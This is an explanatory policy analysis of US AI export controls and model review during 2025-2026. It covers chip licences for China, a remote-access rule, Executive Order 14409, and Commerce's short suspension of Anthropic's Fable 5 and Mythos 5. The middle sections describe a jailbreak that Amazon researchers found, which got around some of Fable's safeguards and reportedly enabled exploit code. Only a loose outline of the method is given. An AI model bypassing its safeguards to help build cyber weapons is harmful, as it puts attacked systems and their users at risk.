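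The House Foreign Affairs Committee published figures on 19 November 2026 showing that, by 11 May, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 chips to companies with Chinese ties, across 21 applications. The chips were Nvidia's H200 and AMD's roughly comparable MI325X. The two manufacturers had asked to sell more than 3.4 million, so BIS approved about a quarter. It approved 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon has identified all four as having ties to the Chinese military. Biden's officials had cited buyers of this kind when they first restricted chips.

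An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, and the AMD chip is somewhat faster. If the manufacturers had delivered every approved chip, China would have gained computing power equal to at least 880,000 H100s, about four times as much as it got from all the H20s it imported up to April 2025. Given these figures, it is hard to argue that Trump kept the substance of Biden's chip policy.

However, Nvidia told the Associated Press that it had made only "limited shipments" and that review and licensing had taken more than half a year. In November it stopped shipping H200s to China despite the approvals. Under Biden, a great deal of computing power reached China despite strict rules for the best chips. By late 2026 the rule for the H200 was looser, but Nvidia was not selling the chip there.

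### A worldwide rule dropped and partly rebuilt

Accounts differ on when the administration abandoned Biden's AI Diffusion Rule. Rozenshtein writes that Trump rescinded it immediately on returning to office. But BIS announced the decision on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, in a press release cited in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* BIS called this a rescission, although at that point it had only stopped enforcing the rule. It removed most of the rule's text from its regulations on 19 November 2026.

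This was a large loosening of what Biden had planned, because about 120 countries avoided caps on their chip imports, but it changed little about what exporters already had to do in January 2025. The older controls on China stayed in force, so Chinese buyers gained nothing.

Parts of the Diffusion Rule had restated earlier BIS guidance, and Morrison Foerster notes that the delay left companies unsure which of those parts still applied. BIS's guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that exporters still needed a licence to supply Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries. Biden's officials had introduced that requirement in 2023, so the guidance left the restrictions unchanged.

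The interim final rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released on 16 November 2026 changed the requirements. Until then, Chinese companies had usually been free to rent chips abroad. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency said it was bringing remote access into line with the limits on physical shipments.

A seller anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another embargoed country. BIS set the threshold at a combined score of 12 million. An H100 scores 15,832, so:

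12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

If a Japanese data centre rents 700 H100s to Chinese customers, the new rule does not require a licence, because the chips' combined score is about 11.1 million. At 800 chips, the score is about 12.7 million and the supplier needs a licence. The requirement still applies if the operator splits the 800 chips between two sites that it runs as a single system, because BIS counts linked data centres together. The rule also covers changes of use, so the operator cannot avoid it by buying the chips for Japanese customers and later renting them to Chinese customers.

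The threshold is much lower than the one Biden set at home, which required an American company to report a cluster once it reached roughly 50,500 H100s, counting 8-bit operations, or about 67 times as many. Trump ended that requirement when he repealed Executive Order 14110.

BIS also began to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), Lutnick had found a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent there would end up elsewhere. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt, though the seller has to report the transaction. A supplier therefore needs a licence to sell these chips to a Malaysian-owned data centre in Malaysia, but not to an American-owned one in the same country. The exemption fits the argument that officials can be more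 lenient with companies they can question and sue. It also protects American cloud companies from the burden of the rule.

The rule looks like a smaller version of the one BIS had just removed. Biden's officials had also wanted licences for chips going to countries such as Malaysia and Brazil, and had favoured American cloud companies. But the new rule sets no national caps and covers five countries instead of most of the world.

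The rule may still change, because BIS issued it without first asking for comments and is accepting them until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

The rule's timing makes it weaker evidence of a settled strategy. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, amid allegations about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation for possibly diverting Nvidia chips to China. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reported that his departure increased concern about Chinese companies renting chips in Southeast Asia. BIS had known about such rentals since at least 2023.

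Four days after the rule's release, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further limits. "The proper chip restrictions are in place," he told CNBC. He spoke the day after the House committee published the H200 approvals, which suggests that the administration did not intend to go back to refusing those licences by default.

BIS had also added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025 when House members asked its head, Jeffrey Kessler, about enforcement at a hearing that S&P Global (2026) covered in July. By CSIS's count, this was the longest gap since 2008. Yet BIS was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

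### Deregulation at home

On 20 January 2025, Trump repealed Executive Order 14110, which had required developers of the largest models to file reports. This left those developers with only voluntary commitments. The repeal left the chip rules unchanged, so it widened the gap between strict controls abroad and light rules at home.

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 aimed to remove regulatory barriers and put more pressure on states that regulate AI, according to Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump's AI Executive Order* (2025). In December he issued an order under which the attorney general can sue states over AI laws. The July plan added no general licensing or reporting duty for developers, so federal rules for them stayed about as light as they were after the repeal.

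### The order of June 2026

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the government a formal role in reviewing new models. The text in the Federal Register told officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under it a developer could:

- ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model";
- give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners";
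- work with officials to choose those partners, who would get the model early and use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the limited early release, so the public might wait longer than that for a model.

Biden's officials used computing power to decide which models to ask about. Trump's order instead covers models based on their hacking abilities, which officials measure with a classified test. The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold. Developers could calculate for themselves whether a model was above Biden's threshold, but they may have to ask the government whether it is above Trump's.

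The order expressly imposed no licensing requirement, so developers' participation remained voluntary, as it had been under Biden's 2024 testing agreements. OpenAI promised within days to comply, and both OpenAI and Anthropic praised the order, according to Lawfare.

### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

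Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with senior officials on Thursday 11 June. Fortune (2026) reported that he also spoke to Bessent that day and told him he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including other companies'.

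On Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, signed by Lutnick. It immediately required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Commerce based the letter partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China. Harvard Law Review and several members of Congress questioned that basis.

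Americans could still legally use both models, but Anthropic withdrew them from everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. Users had lost access to Fable by about ten that evening, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

The government's account came mainly from David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers. Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides had found a *jailbreak*, a way to make a model ignore its safeguards, and that it made a cyber weapon usable. Officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, putting the consumer product ahead of safety, and the administration acted "reluctantly", as Tom's Hardware also reported. Other officials called the letter a last resort after hours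 of talks. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) relays a report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Kessler later told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of the risks.

In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the letter contained no details of the danger. Officials had described only a narrow jailbreak, it said, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the flaws it had seen the model find were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It also said it had tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch, with the American and British governments among others, and that no tester had found a method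 that defeated them broadly. A person close to Anthropic said officials had given it 90 minutes to withdraw the models. The company denied that the White House had raised Chinese access with it. It called the affair a misunderstanding and warned that the same standard would stop almost every new model from any leading developer.

The two sides agree that someone had bypassed some of the safeguards, that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models, and that it had not done so when the letter arrived. They disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Most of the public evidence on this comes from Anthropic, which had a strong commercial interest in the answer. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company acknowledged that Fable had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but reported that all eight other models it tested could do the same, including much weaker ones.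 Outsiders can check that claim if they have the Amazon report. The government has published no comparable evidence, though it may have had intelligence it could not release.

They also disagree about motive. The Pentagon had argued with Anthropic for months over limits on military use of the company's models. According to Rozenshtein, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the letter as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. Sacks denied that the two disputes were connected.

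### How the directive ended

Lutnick eased the restriction on 26 June. In a second letter, he cited "significant progress" and dropped the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations using Mythos 5 (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Reddie notes that the exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic (*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable.

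On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models, and Anthropic made Fable available again the next day. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", and "approve" is the word an official would use for a licence.

By then Anthropic had built a new filter that, by its own figures, blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research, though it said some of this continued existing work. None of these promises is known to be legally binding, so on paper Anthropic's cooperation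 was voluntary again.

For 18 days, though, domestic policy had been stricter than it ever was under Biden, which narrowed the gap. The episode also weakens the argument that controls on chips and models should not be compared on one scale, because BIS sent Anthropic the same kind of letter in 2026 that it had sent Nvidia in 2022.

### Whether voluntary review became licensing

OpenAI's next model went through a similar process without a letter. On 26 June the company released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and said the government had asked for it. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI also said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default". On 8 July the administration gave OpenAI a "green light" for a broad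 release.

In July, a Democratic congressman asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order. He also confirmed that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through the review by other departments that an ordinary licence application gets.

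The framework was due by 1 August. The White House announced that it was finished but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and on 13 October, when Conner wrote about it in Lawfare.

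*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who say it does not cover models whose weights anyone can download. These models were less capable than the best closed ones, which may explain the exemption. But a developer that published the weights of a top model could apparently skip the review, even though this is the only kind of release that nobody can reverse.

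Conner makes his fullest case that this amounts to licensing in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, the liberal think tank where he works. He argues that officials now decide what standards a powerful model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. "No single step creates a licensing regime, but together they amount to one," he writes. He thinks the government should have some power, and allows that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with published reasons and a right to go to court. Without such limits, he warns, a president could secretly approve one company's model and hold back a rival's.

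No law requires a company to submit a model, and the June order explicitly rules out using its framework to create such a requirement. OpenAI could have released GPT-5.6 widely on 26 June without breaking any known rule. The delay was short, at about two weeks.

That reply would be stronger if a developer had turned down a request without suffering consequences. In the nearest case, Anthropic had worked with the government on testing Fable's safeguards before release, which is much of what the June order asks for, but it still got the letter because it would not withdraw the model afterwards. A developer could reasonably conclude that it has to satisfy officials both before and after a release, whatever the framework says. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* similarly suggests that companies complied because resisting would probably have been worse for them.

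The arrangement still lacks most of what makes a licence predictable, such as published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called it an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. A developer might find it less burdensome than a formal licence if officials approve quickly, or more burdensome if they change their minds after a launch. It seems stricter than a voluntary commitment but less strict than a licence, though the gap with a licence seems smaller for models with hacking abilities as strong as those of Mythos.

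In its November chip rule, BIS removed the Diffusion Rule and the export category that Biden's officials had created for model weights. This added to the uncertainty, because developers can no longer use that category to check in advance whether a closed model needs an export licence. Commerce can still require one by letter, as it did in June.

### Each measure on the ladder

The table compares each measure with the position immediately before it.

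| Measure | Rung before | Rung after | Effect on the gap | View it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Abroad** | | | | |
| H20 sales to China stopped, April 2025 | No licence | In effect a ban | Wider | Continuity, in a stricter form |
| AI Diffusion Rule dropped, May 2025 | Worldwide licences about to take effect | No licence for most countries; China unchanged | Narrower than Biden planned | Rupture for most countries, continuity for China |
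| H20 sales allowed again, summer 2025 | In effect a ban | Licence, with 15% for the government | Narrower than in April, but no narrower than under Biden | Continuity on access, rupture on payment |
| H200 sales to China, January 2026 | Licence, presumption of denial | Licence, case by case, with a 25% fee | Narrower | Rupture |
| Guidance on Chinese-owned firms abroad, May 2026 | Licence | Licence | None | Continuity |
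| Remote access to chips, November 2026 | Usually no licence | Licence above about 758 H100s | Wider | Continuity |
| Chips for five more countries, November 2026 | Usually no licence | Licence, unless the buyer is American-owned | Wider | Continuity |
| **At home** | | | | |
| Executive Order 14110 repealed, January 2025 | Compulsory report | Voluntary commitment | Wider | Rupture |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Voluntary commitment | Voluntary commitment | None | Neither; it came after the main change |
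| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Voluntary commitment | Voluntary commitment | None on paper | Continuity with Biden's testing agreements |
| Directive to Anthropic, 12 to 30 June 2026 | Voluntary commitment | Licence for foreign users; in practice, withdrawal for everyone | Much narrower, for 18 days | Rupture |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, June and July 2026 | Voluntary commitment | Voluntary on paper, with government approval in practice | Narrower | Rupture |
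| Unpublished framework, August 2026 | Voluntary commitment | Voluntary on paper; a licence in fact, if Conner is right | None or narrower | Continuity on paper, rupture if Conner is right |
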